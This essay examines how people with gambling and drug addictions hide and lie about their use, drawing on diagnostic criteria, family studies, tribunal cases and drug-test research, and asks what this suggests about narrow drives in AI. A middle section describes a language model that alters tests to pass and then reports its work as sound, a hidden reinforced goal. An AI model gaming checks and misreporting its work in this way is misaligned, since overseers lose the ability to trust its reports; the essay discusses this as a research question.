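# Concealment and lying in addiction, and what they suggest about narrow drives in AI

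## Addiction, lying and the claim to be tested

A person with an addiction keeps taking a drug, or keeps repeating an activity such as gambling, despite serious harm. In a familiar picture of addiction, the person also hides the habit, lies about it when asked and plans carefully around it, while seeming honest and competent in the rest of life. This picture may be relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers now train AI systems hard towards particular results, and such training could go wrong by producing a system that similarly uses its general intelligence for one hidden pursuit.

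An invented case, based on common features of problem gambling, illustrates the pattern. Daniel keeps the accounts for a building-supplies firm and bets on football from his phone most evenings. He has a credit card that his wife, Ruth, does not know about. The statements go to an email address he opened for the purpose, and he deposits money on the days she works late. When their savings fell short of the price of a new roof, he told her falsely that the firm had cut his bonus. At work he reconciles the ledgers to the penny. He once reported an overpayment in his own favour, and he has never taken money from the firm, although he could probably do so for months before anyone noticed.

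### What counts as an addiction

Psychiatrists in the United States and many other countries diagnose addictions with the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The current version, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. For drugs and alcohol, the formal term is "substance use disorder". In the Merck Manual entry *Substance Use Disorders*, Khan prefers this term to "addiction" as more accurate and less loaded.

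A person has a substance use disorder if they meet at least two of 11 criteria within 12 months, none of which mentions lying. Four concern control: taking more than planned, wanting to cut down, spending a great deal of time on the substance, and craving it. Three concern social damage, such as neglecting duties at work or home. Two concern risk, such as using the substance before driving. The remaining two are tolerance, when the usual dose has less effect, and withdrawal, the physical reaction to stopping. The disorder is mild if the person meets two or three criteria, moderate if they meet four or five, and severe if they meet six or more.

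Gambling disorder has a list of its own, and lying is on it. Catania and Griffiths (2021), in *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling Account-Based Tracking*, go through all nine criteria:

- preoccupation with gambling, which includes planning the next venture and thinking of ways to get money for it
- a need for larger stakes to reach the same excitement
- restlessness or irritability on trying to stop
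- repeated failure to stop or cut back
- gambling when distressed
- returning another day to win back losses
- lying "to conceal the extent of involvement with gambling"
- putting a relationship, job or education at risk
- relying on others for money in a crisis that gambling caused

A diagnosis requires at least four of the nine criteria, and meeting eight or nine makes the disorder severe. Daniel meets the lying criterion, but a person could meet the other eight and be a severe case without ever lying. According to PsychiatryOnline's *I feel completely out of control. Why am I doing this?*, the manual also excludes people who gamble only while taking drugs that act on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain.

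Committees of experts wrote the gambling criteria, so the difference between the two lists does not show that gamblers lie and drinkers do not. *Reliability, Validity, and Classification Accuracy of the DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Gambling* (Stinchfield, McCready and colleagues, 2015) reports that two specialists who reviewed the literature for the 1994 edition found little beyond clinicians' opinions and anecdotes. The criterion on lying probably began as something clinicians kept noticing. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 defines gambling and gaming disorders by impaired control, the growing priority of the activity and its continuation despite harm, and the summary in *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11* has no item on lying. The DSM's proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder, which the association still classes as needing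 more research, do include deception.

The definitions also leave some doubt about how competent a person with an addiction is likely to be. The American Psychiatric Association's *What Is a Substance Use Disorder?* describes a focus on the substance so intense that it impairs day-to-day functioning. Khan writes that many people with such a disorder have little or no impairment, or impairment that only their closest family or friends know about. Daniel fits Khan's description much better, though it doesn't show how common people like him are.

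### What happened to "illegal acts"

Until 2013 the gambling list had a tenth criterion, committing crimes such as forgery, fraud, theft or embezzlement to pay for gambling. DSM-5 removed it and lowered the threshold for diagnosis from five criteria to four. The main evidence for removing it came from two studies in which people seldom met the criterion without also meeting several others, so it added almost nothing to the diagnosis. Stinchfield and colleagues then tested the change on eight datasets from Canada, the United States and Spain, covering 3,247 people, and found no significant loss of accuracy.

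The manual still mentions crime in its explanatory text, where the lying criterion can include lying to cover up fraud or theft. Turner, Stinchfield and colleagues (2015), in *Endorsement of Criminal Behavior Amongst Offenders*, point out that this wording counts the cover-up but not the crime itself. Among the 676 Ontario prisoners they surveyed, dropping the illegal acts criterion at the new threshold reduced the number with a gambling disorder from 69 to 63. Merging it with the lying criterion, so that reporting either was enough to meet it, brought the number back to 67. The DSM dropped a similar item, "legal problems", from the substance list for similar reasons. Few people met it and it discriminated poorly, as *Molecular genetics of cocaine use disorders in humans* records.

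A criterion can be useless for diagnosis and still describe many people. In *A Comparison of DSM-IV-TR and DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Gambling Disorder*, Jiménez-Murcia, Granero and colleagues (2019) found that 23% of 2,081 patients seeking treatment for gambling at a Barcelona hospital met the old criterion. (Elsewhere the paper puts the share above half for men, which is inconsistent with the 23%; the lower figure agrees better with its other counts.) Even 23% may be too low. Stinchfield and colleagues note that people who write bad cheques often do not think of it as a crime, and that clinicians describe patients who admit to offences only later in treatment.

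### Concealment, lies and self-deception

Daniel deceives Ruth in several ways, and only some of them are lies. Under the most widely accepted definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when they make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. Daniel's story about the bonus meets all four conditions. It would still be a lie if Ruth had not believed it, or if the firm had in fact cut the bonus that morning without his knowledge.

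Concealment is broader than lying and means keeping others from learning of a behaviour, whether by silence, by hiding evidence or by lying. The secret email address is concealment without any statement, and so is saying nothing while Ruth assumes that the savings are intact. If she asks what he did all evening and he truthfully says that he had a report to finish, but leaves out the two hours of betting, he has misled her with a true statement, which philosophers call paltering. Some writers would count withholding information as lying too, but that blurs a distinction that matters for evidence. The DSM criterion covers only lies, so a gambler whose family never asks can hide everything for years without meeting it.

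Proving that someone lied requires both their statement and a record to check it against. Catania and Griffiths studied the account data of 982 customers of an online betting company and judged that lying is hard to detect from such data. Their examples of lying are a customer who tells the company's staff that he deposited nothing yesterday when the records show a deposit, and one who blames his losses on a hacker.

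The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal account in which some motive or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep a false belief against the evidence. The person may also behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether people deceive themselves on purpose. If they do, it is puzzling how the same person can both know about the trick and fail to see it. The philosopher Alfred Mele avoids this puzzle by arguing that self-deception does not require intention, only biased handling of evidence. For example, Daniel might remember his wins clearly and blame each losing month on bad luck. If he then tells Ruth "I can stop whenever I like", he has said something false, but he is lying only if he doesn't believe it.

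Pickard (2016) argues in *Denial in Addiction* that self-deception is a large part of why people keep using drugs. People who do not see that a drug is causing their troubles lack one strong reason to stop. She offers this as an alternative to the disputed view that they use drugs under compulsion. People who admit to an addiction may not see themselves accurately either. Walker, in *Addiction and self-deception*, discusses the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that people who describe themselves as addicts, and believe they have lost control, are deceiving themselves.

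Researchers do not always keep these categories apart. Sampedro, Merín and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Deception in Addiction Rehabilitation*, gave a 12-item "self-deception" questionnaire to 122 people in Spanish rehabilitation centres. Half the items measure "manipulation", and one of these describes lying to other people, since it asks whether the person often gives the most convenient answer instead of the truth. The other half measure "mystification", a distorted view of one's own life, with items such as "I live a lie". Someone who agrees with that has at least partly seen through the deception. The scores are still informative, but a high total does not show whether people were deceiving themselves, others or both.

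### Three claims inside one picture

The common picture of a person like Daniel combines three claims, about motive, skill and character. Any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim is that the motive is narrow, aimed at one kind of outcome such as a drug or a bet. The Barcelona sample fits this claim, since 81% of patients had trouble with a single form of gambling, usually slot machines. But a narrow behaviour can serve a broad motive. If Daniel bets because it stops him feeling anxious, he wants relief, and drink might work as well. Evidence against narrowness would be people who switch easily from one addiction to another when the first becomes unavailable, or whose gambling is part of a general appetite for risk. The same study also offers some evidence of this kind, because patients who scored higher on novelty seeking had more severe gambling problems.

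According to the claim about skill, the person hides and pursues the activity with general planning skills that serve any goal, such as foreseeing consequences, ordering steps and working out what other people believe. Daniel's timing of his deposits would be an example. Signs that the concealment is mere routine would count against the claim. If Ruth changed her shifts and Daniel kept depositing on the old days, or if he kept deleting messages after she had found out everything, he would be repeating a habit rather than adjusting a plan. It would also count against the claim if people with poor planning skills hid their addictions just as well as people with good ones. The Spanish study fits the claim less well, because people who reported more manipulation also reported more impulsivity, on a scale that includes lack of planning. But the answers are self-reports from people already in treatment,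 and a person can be impulsive about drugs and still scheme effectively to get them.

The claim about character is that honesty survives elsewhere, and testing it requires deciding what "elsewhere" covers. If Daniel stole from his firm to place bets, his good record at work would be gone, but the theft would still serve the gambling. Spillover is dishonesty in matters where the addiction has nothing to gain, such as lying about his qualifications or cheating a friend at cards for no stake. The old illegal-acts criterion covered only crimes that paid for gambling, so the Barcelona figures can neither confirm nor refute the claim. Honest conduct is ambiguous too, because a man who needs his salary to bet has a selfish reason to keep accurate books. The strongest evidence would come from comparing people with addictions to similar people without them, in situations where lying would benefit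 them and nobody could check. If those with addictions lied more, that would count against the claim, but showing that the addiction was the cause would also require evidence from before it began.

Some of these claims can be true of a person while others are false. A gambler might be a skilled planner but lie habitually about other things as well as gambling. Another person might be truthful about everything except drinking, but hide the bottles so badly that the whole family knows.

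### How training shapes a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine how likely it is to produce each possible next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. The training program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can produce grammatical prose, working code and plausible arguments. It also acquires some ability to track what different people in a story know, because many sentences are hard to predict without it.

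Developers then train the model to behave in particular ways, partly by showing it examples and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and human judges, another model or an automatic check scores each attempt. The training program then makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a programming problem. Three pass the tests and score 1, and seven fail and score 0, so the average is 0.3. In a simple version of the method, the program pushes the probability of each passing attempt up in proportion to 0.7 (its score minus the average) and that of each failing attempt down in proportion to 0.3.

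The push depends only on the score, so if one of the three passing attempts altered the tests instead of solving the problem, it receives the same 0.7 as the honest solutions. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend. Reinforcement of this kind changes the parameters to make some behaviour more likely, and it need not involve anything like pleasure or craving.

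If a reviewer reads the model's account of its work and marks down any attempt that admits to altering the tests, attempts that alter the tests and describe the work as sound will score higher than those that admit it. The model has already learned to write reassuring prose from ordinary writing, so training only has to connect that skill to a new use, much as Daniel learned to keep track of money for his job and then found the skill useful at home. Researchers call the result a reinforced goal if the model keeps steering towards the rewarded outcome when circumstances change and its old method no longer works. If the model only repeats the old method, the result is closer to a habit. A goal that the model pursues and does not disclose when asked is a hidden objective.

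It is an open question whether training an AI model hard towards one kind of result can produce the whole pattern in Daniel's case. The model would use all its general skills to pursue and conceal one reinforced goal, while answering honestly about everything else. If this can happen, a developer who tests the model's honesty on ordinary subjects could find no dishonesty and miss the problem. If dishonesty tends to spread to other subjects, such tests are more likely to catch it, though the behaviour might also do wider damage. The comparison may fail altogether, because a compulsion in a person and a reinforced goal in a model could work too differently for us to learn much about one from the other.

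## Case histories and family accounts of how use is hidden

Daniel is invented, but families of real gamblers describe similar arrangements. *Demographics and help-seeking among significant others contacting the Swedish gambling helpline* (Forsström, Molander and colleagues, 2025) analysed three years of contacts from 4,111 partners, relatives and friends of people who gambled. In records made after each conversation, counsellors noted how 2,523 of the callers had found out about the gambling. The gambler had told about 40% of them. Most of the others had worked it out from missing money, unpaid bills or gambling receipts. Among partners, 58% found out in one of those ways, although most partners lived with the gambler.

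The counsellors' form had one option for "the gambler told me", which would cover both unprompted confessions and those that followed a question about, say, the rent. The 40% may therefore include gamblers who confessed only when asked.

Gambling is also unusually easy to hide, because it causes no smell or slurred speech and doesn't show up on a drug test. Families probably notice heavy drinking or drug use sooner, so findings about gamblers may not apply to drinkers or drug users.

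### What relatives noticed

Azemi, Avdyli and Bytyqi (2023), in *Understanding gambling in the United Kingdom*, interviewed nine women in London for about 40 minutes each. All had a gambler in the family: four were ex-wives, four were daughters and one was a sister. They were recruited through participants' referrals (snowball sampling). None of the families had known when the gambling began. When the women raised it, the gamblers denied it, and one ex-husband said he had been helping a cousin and other relatives with money.

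Some of the gamblers' responses took no planning. Three of the daughters reported verbal abuse and threats when they confronted the gambler with evidence. Threats can keep a family quiet about as well as a convincing lie. The paper attributes an identical quotation to all three daughters, so the exact wording is doubtful.

Ray, Grimani and colleagues (2026), in *Affected others' perspectives on the burden, drivers, and prevention of gambling-related harms*, held four focus groups in north-east England. Ten participants were adults harmed by someone else's gambling, and ten were teenagers who lived with a parent or guardian who gambled. The adults often mistook the early signs for a phase and recognised the harm only once it was severe. Some participants had kept the secret themselves out of shame, which left the gambler with less to hide. One teenager told no friends because it was embarrassing,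 and an adult said that people hide it because they don't want anyone to know.

The teenagers also described a broader loss of trust. One asked why she should take advice from adults who could not even stop gambling. She was judging the adults' reliability, and her question does not show that her parent lied about anything else. The researchers did not measure how serious the parents' gambling was, so some parents may not have had a gambling disorder.

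### What gamblers say they did

Dekel, Ekenna and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative exploration of gambling harm among UK veterans*, interviewed 14 former members of the UK armed forces by video call. Thirteen were men, and all 14 said gambling had harmed them. The lies they recalled were mostly small and domestic. One man told his wife the money had gone on bills or the car. Another borrowed from his brother for "rent or food" after losing everything at roulette. A third said after dinner that he was going for a walk, and went to the betting shop.

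Several of the veterans had practical reasons for secrecy while they were serving. Two said that when they asked for help, they heard that admitting to money problems could get them discharged. One said he spent 13 months unpaid in a military corrective centre after disclosing his debts. People with no addiction also hide things from employers who punish disclosure, so we can learn little about addiction itself from this part of the secrecy.

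Secrecy could also keep the gambling going. One veteran kept betting because he hoped to win the money back before anyone found out. A family that knows about a debt can pay it off slowly out of wages, but someone hiding one needs money that nobody will miss, and a big win is one of the few ways to get it.

*How a concerned family member, friend or member of the public can help someone* (Bond, Jorm and colleagues, 2016) reports a Delphi study, in which panels of experts rate a list of statements over several rounds and see how the others voted in between. The panels had 66 members: 28 people with a history of gambling problems, six relatives or friends of gamblers, and 32 professionals. They chose advice for the public, including signs of a gambling problem. At least 80% of both panels endorsed 77 of the 153 proposed signs.

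Some of the panellists with gambling histories doubted that families would see these signs. One wrote that theirs were "never noticed by my own family". Another said they would never have shown many of them in front of family or friends, so only the venue's staff saw them. These comments were optional, and the paper does not report how many panellists agreed. The former gamblers on the panel also had experience as advocates or peer supporters, so they may have been more used than most to describing their past as deceptive.

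Not everyone who hides gambling regards it as lying. *The Experience of Couples in the Process of Treatment of Pathological Gambling* reports that some gamblers in therapy still did not want to tell their partners everything, and one of them described what he held back as "personal things" and not really lies. The patients in *Gambling and hidden practices in forensic psychiatry* rarely spoke about debts or gambling. When an interviewer asked one of them whether the subject ever came up with staff, he answered "No".

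### The planning in one case

Interviews like these give only a sentence or two about each deception. *How Casinos Enable Gambling Addicts* (Rosengren, 2016), a magazine article, gives a fuller account of one person's methods. Its subject is Scott Stevens, the chief operating officer of an Ohio company. Stevens first tried casino gambling in 2006, and over the next few years he stole nearly $4 million from his employer to play slot machines. His wife, Stacy, learned of the theft when he lost his job in January 2012. He killed himself that August, and she later sued the casino and the machines' manufacturer.

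The sources disagree on some details. The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *Stevens v. MTR Gaming Group, Inc* (2016) puts the theft at over $7 million and says that he kept gambling for ten months after he was fired, while Rosengren's dates give six and a half months. The court was repeating the allegations in the lawsuit, which it had to take as true at that stage.

When Stevens ran out of cash at the casino, he would leave, write a cheque on a company account and come back with more, sometimes three or four times in a day. His job required him to know how the accounts worked, and he used that knowledge to fund his gambling. The company was likely to notice eventually, because he was taking millions of dollars. After his dismissal he went through $150,000 of retirement savings, $50,000 from his wife's and daughters' investment accounts and a $110,000 bank loan.

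He also needed time to gamble that nobody would ask about. He oversaw companies in several places, so his colleagues did not question his absences. He was always home in time for dinner, and on family trips to Las Vegas he always turned up for lunch. He planned his gambling around the absences people would notice. A man who spoke to the Center for Public Integrity (2014) had a simpler schedule. His wife worked nights, and once the children were in bed he gambled online from eight in the evening until four in the morning, sometimes falling asleep in the chair. Gambling takes time away from other things, and other people may notice. One of the veterans lost friends partly because he kept disappearing halfway through an evening.

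Once Stevens was unemployed, he needed better cover stories. He was still gambling as often as five or six times a week, and he told Stacy that he was seeing his therapist, networking or going to other appointments. When he won, he also had to explain the money, since the household had lost his salary, and he said he had been trading online. This was believable because he had a master's degree in business and finance. To invent such a story, a person has to work out what the listener already knows and what she will infer from it. The veterans used the same ability when they made excuses about bills and car repairs, but their excuses were easier to check because a garage normally gives customers an invoice.

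Stevens hid the evidence mostly by arranging things in advance. He handled all the couple's finances, kept separate bank accounts, and gave his work address for casino post and for the tax forms that recorded his winnings. He evidently used ordinary administrative foresight to work out where each transaction would leave a trace. But he could not control other people's records. Rosengren writes that the company detected irregularities, while Courthouse News reports that he confessed after a tax audit. Post can also expose gambling at home, and 14% of the partners who called the Swedish helpline had found demand letters or invoices.

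It is harder to document how closely Stevens tracked what other people knew. When he phoned Stacy to say he had taken some money, she guessed ten thousand dollars, and then a hundred thousand. He told her only that it was "enough", and never told her the full amount. Her guesses had shown him how little she knew, and he may have used that to decide how much to admit. He may equally have been too ashamed to say the number. His brother-in-law, who occasionally gambled beside him, did not suspect a problem, so Stevens was giving different people different impressions.

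Giving people different impressions requires knowing what each of them believes, and it fails when they talk to each other. According to Forsström and colleagues, someone other than the gambler had told 14% of relatives and 15% of friends about the problem. The figure for partners was only 2.5%, which suggests that the person with the most at stake is often the last to hear from others.

After discovery, a person has to repair trust, or at least appear to. Seeing a therapist would reassure most spouses, and Stevens used his therapy as an excuse to go to the casino. One panellist in the study by Bond and colleagues persuaded both a partner and an employer that the problem was over, then gambled for three more years. Doing this well requires knowing what other people will accept as proof of change, which also helps someone who sincerely wants to make amends. Promises alone eventually stop working.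 One veteran promised to stop every time his wife threatened to throw him out, and eventually she believed nothing he said. Instead of relying on promises, some of the women in *Strengthening the service experiences of women impacted by gambling-related intimate partner violence* protected their money by opening new accounts and limiting their partners' access to funds, though this was often very difficult where the partner was violent.

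The Stevens case supports the claim that general planning skills can serve an addiction, but the skills involved were fairly ordinary. Much of his success in hiding the gambling came from his position, since he could sign company cheques, ran the family's finances and had a job in which absences looked normal. His planning got him through each week without discovery, but it never included a realistic way to pay the money back, and he does not seem to have been able to plan the gambling itself.

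Rosengren also describes a man who was meticulous about money long before he gambled, and who raised funds for his daughters' school and its science lab. This fits the idea that he remained honest and competent outside gambling. But the description comes largely from people who had believed him about everything, and nobody reports checking his conduct in those other matters.

### Professionals who kept working

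Disciplinary hearings can provide some of that checking, because investigators use bank records to check what a person did. *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Richard Noel Sedgley* (2017), a Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal case, concerned an English solicitor who had run his own practice for about 28 years. Between 15 February and 20 April 2016, he made 59 transfers totalling £1,204,000 from an account that held his clients' money to his personal account, and used the money to gamble online.

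That total is more than was ever missing at one time, because he kept putting money back. He made 35 repayments, mostly from winnings, and kept a handwritten running total of what he owed. The shortage peaked at £366,000, and by mid-June he had repaid all of it.

During those months he was working long hours, including weekends, to cover for a colleague who had died. Two solicitors who had known him for many years testified to his honesty, and one had assumed, on first hearing of trouble at the firm, that an assistant was to blame. The tribunal accepted that until then he had been thoroughly honest and hard-working. But his work suffered. He had not reconciled the client account, which means checking the firm's own books against the bank's figures, since the end of January. He blamed a staff member's long illness and the extra work after the colleague's death. Whatever the reason, reconciliation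 was the task most likely to expose the transfers. His wife described him at the time as moody, very depressed and sometimes verbally aggressive.

Sedgley said that he had been in a "kamikaze" state of mind and had not considered whether he was doing wrong. The tribunal accepted that he was addicted and grieving, but still found that he had acted dishonestly, because each transfer took several deliberate steps and his running total showed that he knew the money was not his. The tribunal had no medical evidence about his state of mind, so it inferred his knowledge from his conduct. The case is therefore good evidence of deliberate, organised action to support gambling, but much weaker evidence of lying. Sedgley ran the firm alone, had nobody to deceive about the accounts from day to day, and admitted taking the money as soon as an investigator asked.

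A longer case involved more active concealment. *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Kam Cheung Mak* (Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, 2018) sets out the regulator's evidence that a partner in a small London firm made 204 transfers from client money, worth about £512,000, between July 2011 and May 2016. He moved the money through the firm's office account to his own, gambled with it, and returned most of it the same way. In June 2011 an investigator had looked at his use of a ledger, and he had confirmed that its old debts were cleared. The next month he began these transfers, which he recorded in the same ledger. Another investigator interviewed him in August 2016, and he made more transfers that November.

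Mak was not especially careful. Almost all the transfers were in round sums, which the accounting rules prohibited, and he entered them in a ledger that anyone at the firm could have read. His business partner argued that he had hidden them in a "sophisticated and sustained manner". But Legal Futures' *Solicitor "abrogated any responsibility" for firm's finances while partner used money to fund gambling habit* reports that she accepted she had taken no part in running the firm's finances, so he could probably have hidden the transfers with much less sophistication. Legal Futures' *Solicitor used £500,000 from client account to fund gambling addiction* reports that he also drank in secret before he began to bet online, which suggests that his motive was broader than a taste for gambling. He told the tribunal that the stress of running the practice had taken its toll.

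Hospital staff who steal drugs for their own use face closer checks than either solicitor did, because hospitals keep count of controlled drugs. They also have a strong reason to work well, since losing the job would cut off their supply. Specialists who treat doctors with addictions often say that their patients' work is among the last things to suffer, after family life and friendships. This is a clinical impression based on doctors whose addiction was eventually discovered, often through a colleague's report or a monitoring programme.

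In the best-known American case, David Kwiatkowski, a hospital technician who moved between temporary jobs, stole the painkiller fentanyl from supplies meant for patients and infected more than 40 people with hepatitis C. Hospitals in Pennsylvania and Arizona had already removed him after incidents involving the drug, but he found work in other states. He kept working for so long largely because employers and staffing agencies failed to warn one another, and much less because he was good at hiding what he did. A federal court sentenced him to 39 years in prison in 2013.

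### Who gets into the record

Most of these people came to researchers' or journalists' attention because their concealment failed or because they sought help. The studies may understate how well concealment can work, because they miss gamblers who are still hiding their gambling. They also miss people who told their partners early or never hid anything, so they may overstate how common concealment is. People in court cases and news reports are also more likely to have had jobs that gave them access to large sums.

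People with more severe problems are also more likely to seek help. Bond and colleagues cite American survey results in which 4% of people with five symptoms of pathological gambling had sought professional help, compared with 76% of those with ten. Studies that recruit through treatment or support services therefore contain a far higher share of severe cases than the population does, and people with severe problems usually have more to hide.

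The accounts are also retrospective. Several of the London women blamed themselves for not noticing or acting earlier, but a late night or a missing sum looks much more suspicious once you know the explanation. Gamblers reinterpret the past too. Sedgley told the tribunal that he had come to understand his actions only through counselling, so his description of his state of mind drew partly on what he had learned afterwards. Years later, a lie can seem more planned than it was, or more like a symptom.

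Relatives and colleagues each see only part of a person's life. A wife, for example, can rarely vouch for her husband's conduct at work. The solicitors who testified for Sedgley had seen little of him during the months in question. None of the studies asked families without an addiction how much they hide from each other. Many people conceal a purchase or a debt from their spouse, so interviews with gamblers' families cannot show how much more concealment addiction adds.

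## How often people misreport their use, and when they tell the truth

Families can describe concealment only if they discovered it, but drug tests can also reveal use that a family never knew about. Researchers ask people about their use, test their urine or hair, and count how many of those who test positive had denied it. Gambling leaves no trace in the body, so most of this evidence concerns drugs, alcohol and tobacco.

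The share of users who deny their use ranges from under 2% to well over half, depending on whom the researchers asked, how they tested and what people might lose by admitting it.

### From the clinic to the police cell

Almost everyone told the truth in a 2014 study of 494 people entering outpatient treatment in the United States (Cochran, Stitzer and colleagues, *Clinically relevant characteristics associated with early treatment drug use versus abstinence*). Urine tests found that 133 had recently taken the cannabis, stimulant or opioid they had named as their main problem, and only two of these people said they had not used it in the past 30 days. But people could join the study only if they had already admitted to a substance problem and recent drug use, so those most inclined to deny it were probably left out.

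Patients denied use more often once treatment was under way. *Denial of urinalysis-confirmed opioid use in prescription opioid dependence* (Hilario, Griffin and colleagues, 2015) compared weekly urine tests with patients' own reports during a 12-week trial. Patients denied using opioids in 149 of 650 positive tests (23%) and truthfully reported their use in the rest. Of the 246 patients who used opioids during the trial, 109 (44%) denied it at least once, most of them only once.

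Denial can also increase within days. *Drug Use After Emergency Department‐Initiated Injectable Buprenorphine* reports on a trial of a medicine for opioid addiction. At the start, 29% of patients who tested positive for cocaine had not reported using it. A week later, the figure was 42%. Patients who have just begun treatment may find a relapse harder to admit than the drug use that brought them in.

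Research volunteers usually have less to lose by admitting drug use. Binkowska, Pałczyński and colleagues (2026), in *Substance use assessment*, asked 75 adults in Warsaw to fill in a questionnaire privately and seal it in an envelope. The volunteers also gave hair samples, which showed drug use over about three months. Sixteen (21%) had taken a drug they had not listed. The rate was higher among people who tested positive for a given drug. For example, four of the ten people with cocaine in their hair had not listed it. Some volunteers had joined as drug-free controls, which may have given them a small reason to hide drug use.

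Pregnant women may fear disapproval from medical staff and, in some places, losing custody of their children. In one study summarised in *Validity of self-report measures of cannabis use compared to biological samples*, only 36% of the women with cannabis in their urine had reported using it. But the urine test detected cannabis in only 46% of the women who said they had used it, so both methods missed many users.

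Admitting drug use carries more obvious risks in police custody. McGregor and Makkai (2003), in *Self-reported Drug Use*, analysed interviews and urine samples from 6,477 adults held by Australian police. The interviews were confidential and police could not read the answers. Even so, 32% of those who tested positive for heroin denied using it in the past two or three days. The figures were 37% for cocaine and 43% for methamphetamine. People on probation have similar reasons to hide their use. In *Community supervision during Oregon’s partial decriminalization Measure 110*, 63% of 116 drug users under supervision expected a penalty if their officer found out about their use, although the state had partly decriminalised drugs.

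### How a test's limits change the figure

Someone who denies using a drug and then tests positive may not have lied. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 detainees whether they have used methamphetamine in the past two days, then test their urine. The test detects any use in the past four days and gives a false positive for 2% of people who have not used the drug in that time. McGregor and Makkai give similar figures, with a detection time of two to four days and false positives in 1–2% of cases.

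Suppose 200 of the detainees have used the drug in the past four days, 160 of them in the past two. All 200 test positive, and so do 16 of the other 800 because of test errors. Of these 216 people, 130 say yes to the question and 86 say no, so 40% appear to have lied.

But 16 of the 86 had false-positive results, and 40 had used the drug three or four days earlier and answered correctly. That leaves 30 who lied. Dividing by the 160 people who had used the drug in the past two days, the right comparison group, gives a false-denial rate of 19%, less than half the first estimate.

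False positives distort estimates of lying most when few people use a drug. If only 20 of the 1,000 had used it, and all 20 admitted it, the same error rate would add about 20 false positives, and half of the people who tested positive would wrongly appear to be lying. Researchers can also overcorrect for false positives. In *Assessment of rates of recanting and hair testing*, a study of British 18-year-olds, published error rates predicted 190 false positives for illegal drugs other than cannabis, but there were only 19 possible false positives.

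A drug test can also miss lies about use outside its detection window. If the question covers the past month, someone who used the drug ten days ago and denies it will test negative and count as truthful.

Real figures also vary greatly with the question's wording. When McGregor and Makkai counted denials of any use in the past 30 days, the share fell from 43% to 20% for methamphetamine and from 32% to 20% for heroin. They attributed the difference mainly to people misjudging when they last used. Connections' *Self-reported illicit drug use in research and considerations for the future* (2023), which summarises a meta-analysis of 207 studies, suggests that people may also be more comfortable admitting to use that sounds further in the past. For example, a detainee who used heroin yesterday can say they used it "in the last month", which is true but misleading.

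Even the 20% may include people who did not know what they had taken. Among the Australian detainees who said they had recently used ecstasy, 65% tested positive for methamphetamine and only 20% for ecstasy.

A urine test is a poor check on whether someone has used cannabis in the last two days, because heavy users can test positive for up to 30 days. *Polydrug use among police detainees* (Patterson, Sullivan and Bricknell, 2018) found that 37% of detainees who tested positive for cannabis had not reported using it in the previous 48 hours, but many of them may have answered truthfully.

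### When drinkers' reports are accurate

The body clears alcohol within hours, so researchers can't use a breath test to check what someone says about last month's drinking. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologists Linda and Mark Sobell instead compared problem drinkers' accounts of events such as arrests and hospital stays with official records, and found that most of the accounts were accurate. They also developed Timeline Followback, in which an interviewer goes through a calendar with the drinker day by day, using holidays and other memorable dates as prompts.

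The Sobells concluded that drinkers generally report their drinking accurately if they are sober, in a clinical or research setting, and assured of confidentiality. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of self-reported measures of alcohol consumption* still recommends a breath test before the interview and conditions that encourage honest answers. Sobriety matters partly because alcohol affects memory, so a drunk person's wrong answer may not be a lie.

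The calendar method also works for other drugs. *Validity of Timeline Follow-Back for self-reported use of cannabis* (2012), a meta-analysis, concluded that the method validly detects illegal drug use in people with substance use disorders. *Rationale, design and methods of VA-BRAVE*, which describes a trial for American veterans with opioid addiction, adds that reporting drug use should carry no penalty. These results count against the idea that people with addictions lie about their use by reflex, though they do not measure honesty in unrelated matters.

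The meta-analysis of 207 studies found good to excellent agreement between reports and tests, and better agreement when the answer had no consequences for the person. However, high overall agreement can be misleading, because it includes people who truthfully say they have not used a drug. Among the Australian detainees, reports and tests for cocaine agreed 98% of the time, although 37% of those who tested positive had denied using it. Very few detainees had taken cocaine, so truthful non-users accounted for most of the agreement.

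### Asking gamblers whether they have lied

Gambling researchers have to rely mostly on what people tell them. In 1997 Johnson and colleagues introduced a two-question test, the Lie/Bet. The first question is whether a person has ever felt the need to bet more and more money, and the second is whether they have ever had to lie to people important to them about how much they gambled. A yes to either question counts as a sign of problem gambling.

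*Risk factors, physical and mental health burden* reports that the test correctly identified 99% of male problem gamblers and 91% of men without a problem in the first study. A follow-up that included women gave figures of 100% and 85%. The test's two questions, one about lying to family and one about bigger bets, were the best predictors of pathological gambling, which is some evidence that lying to family is common among serious gamblers. But a gambler could test positive by answering yes only to the question about bigger bets, so the 99% does not show how many had lied.

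The screen also works only if gamblers will admit to a stranger that they have lied to their families, and evidently many will. Daniel might answer yes on an anonymous form and still tell Ruth that evening that he had been working.

*Gambling Problems Are Associated with Alcohol Misuse and Insomnia* reports a positive predictive value of 0.92 for the Lie/Bet, meaning that 92% of people who tested positive had the disorder. That figure depends on how common the disorder is in the group tested. If 1% of 10,000 adults had it, a test with the accuracy found in the first study would give 99 correct positives and 891 false ones, so only 10% of the positive results would be correct.

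Later validation studies have mostly compared one questionnaire with another. *Assessing potential brief screening questions for use within different social care‐related contexts* describes a study by Dowling and colleagues in which 837 mental health patients answered nine short gambling screens and a longer questionnaire. If a patient hid his gambling on both a short screen and the longer questionnaire, the short screen would be scored as having correctly cleared him.

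### Whether denial follows the consequences

If people lie about drugs to avoid trouble, they should deny use more often when admitting it would have worse consequences. Results from clinics and police cells broadly fit this, but people entering treatment differ from detainees in many other ways, so comparisons within a single group are more informative.

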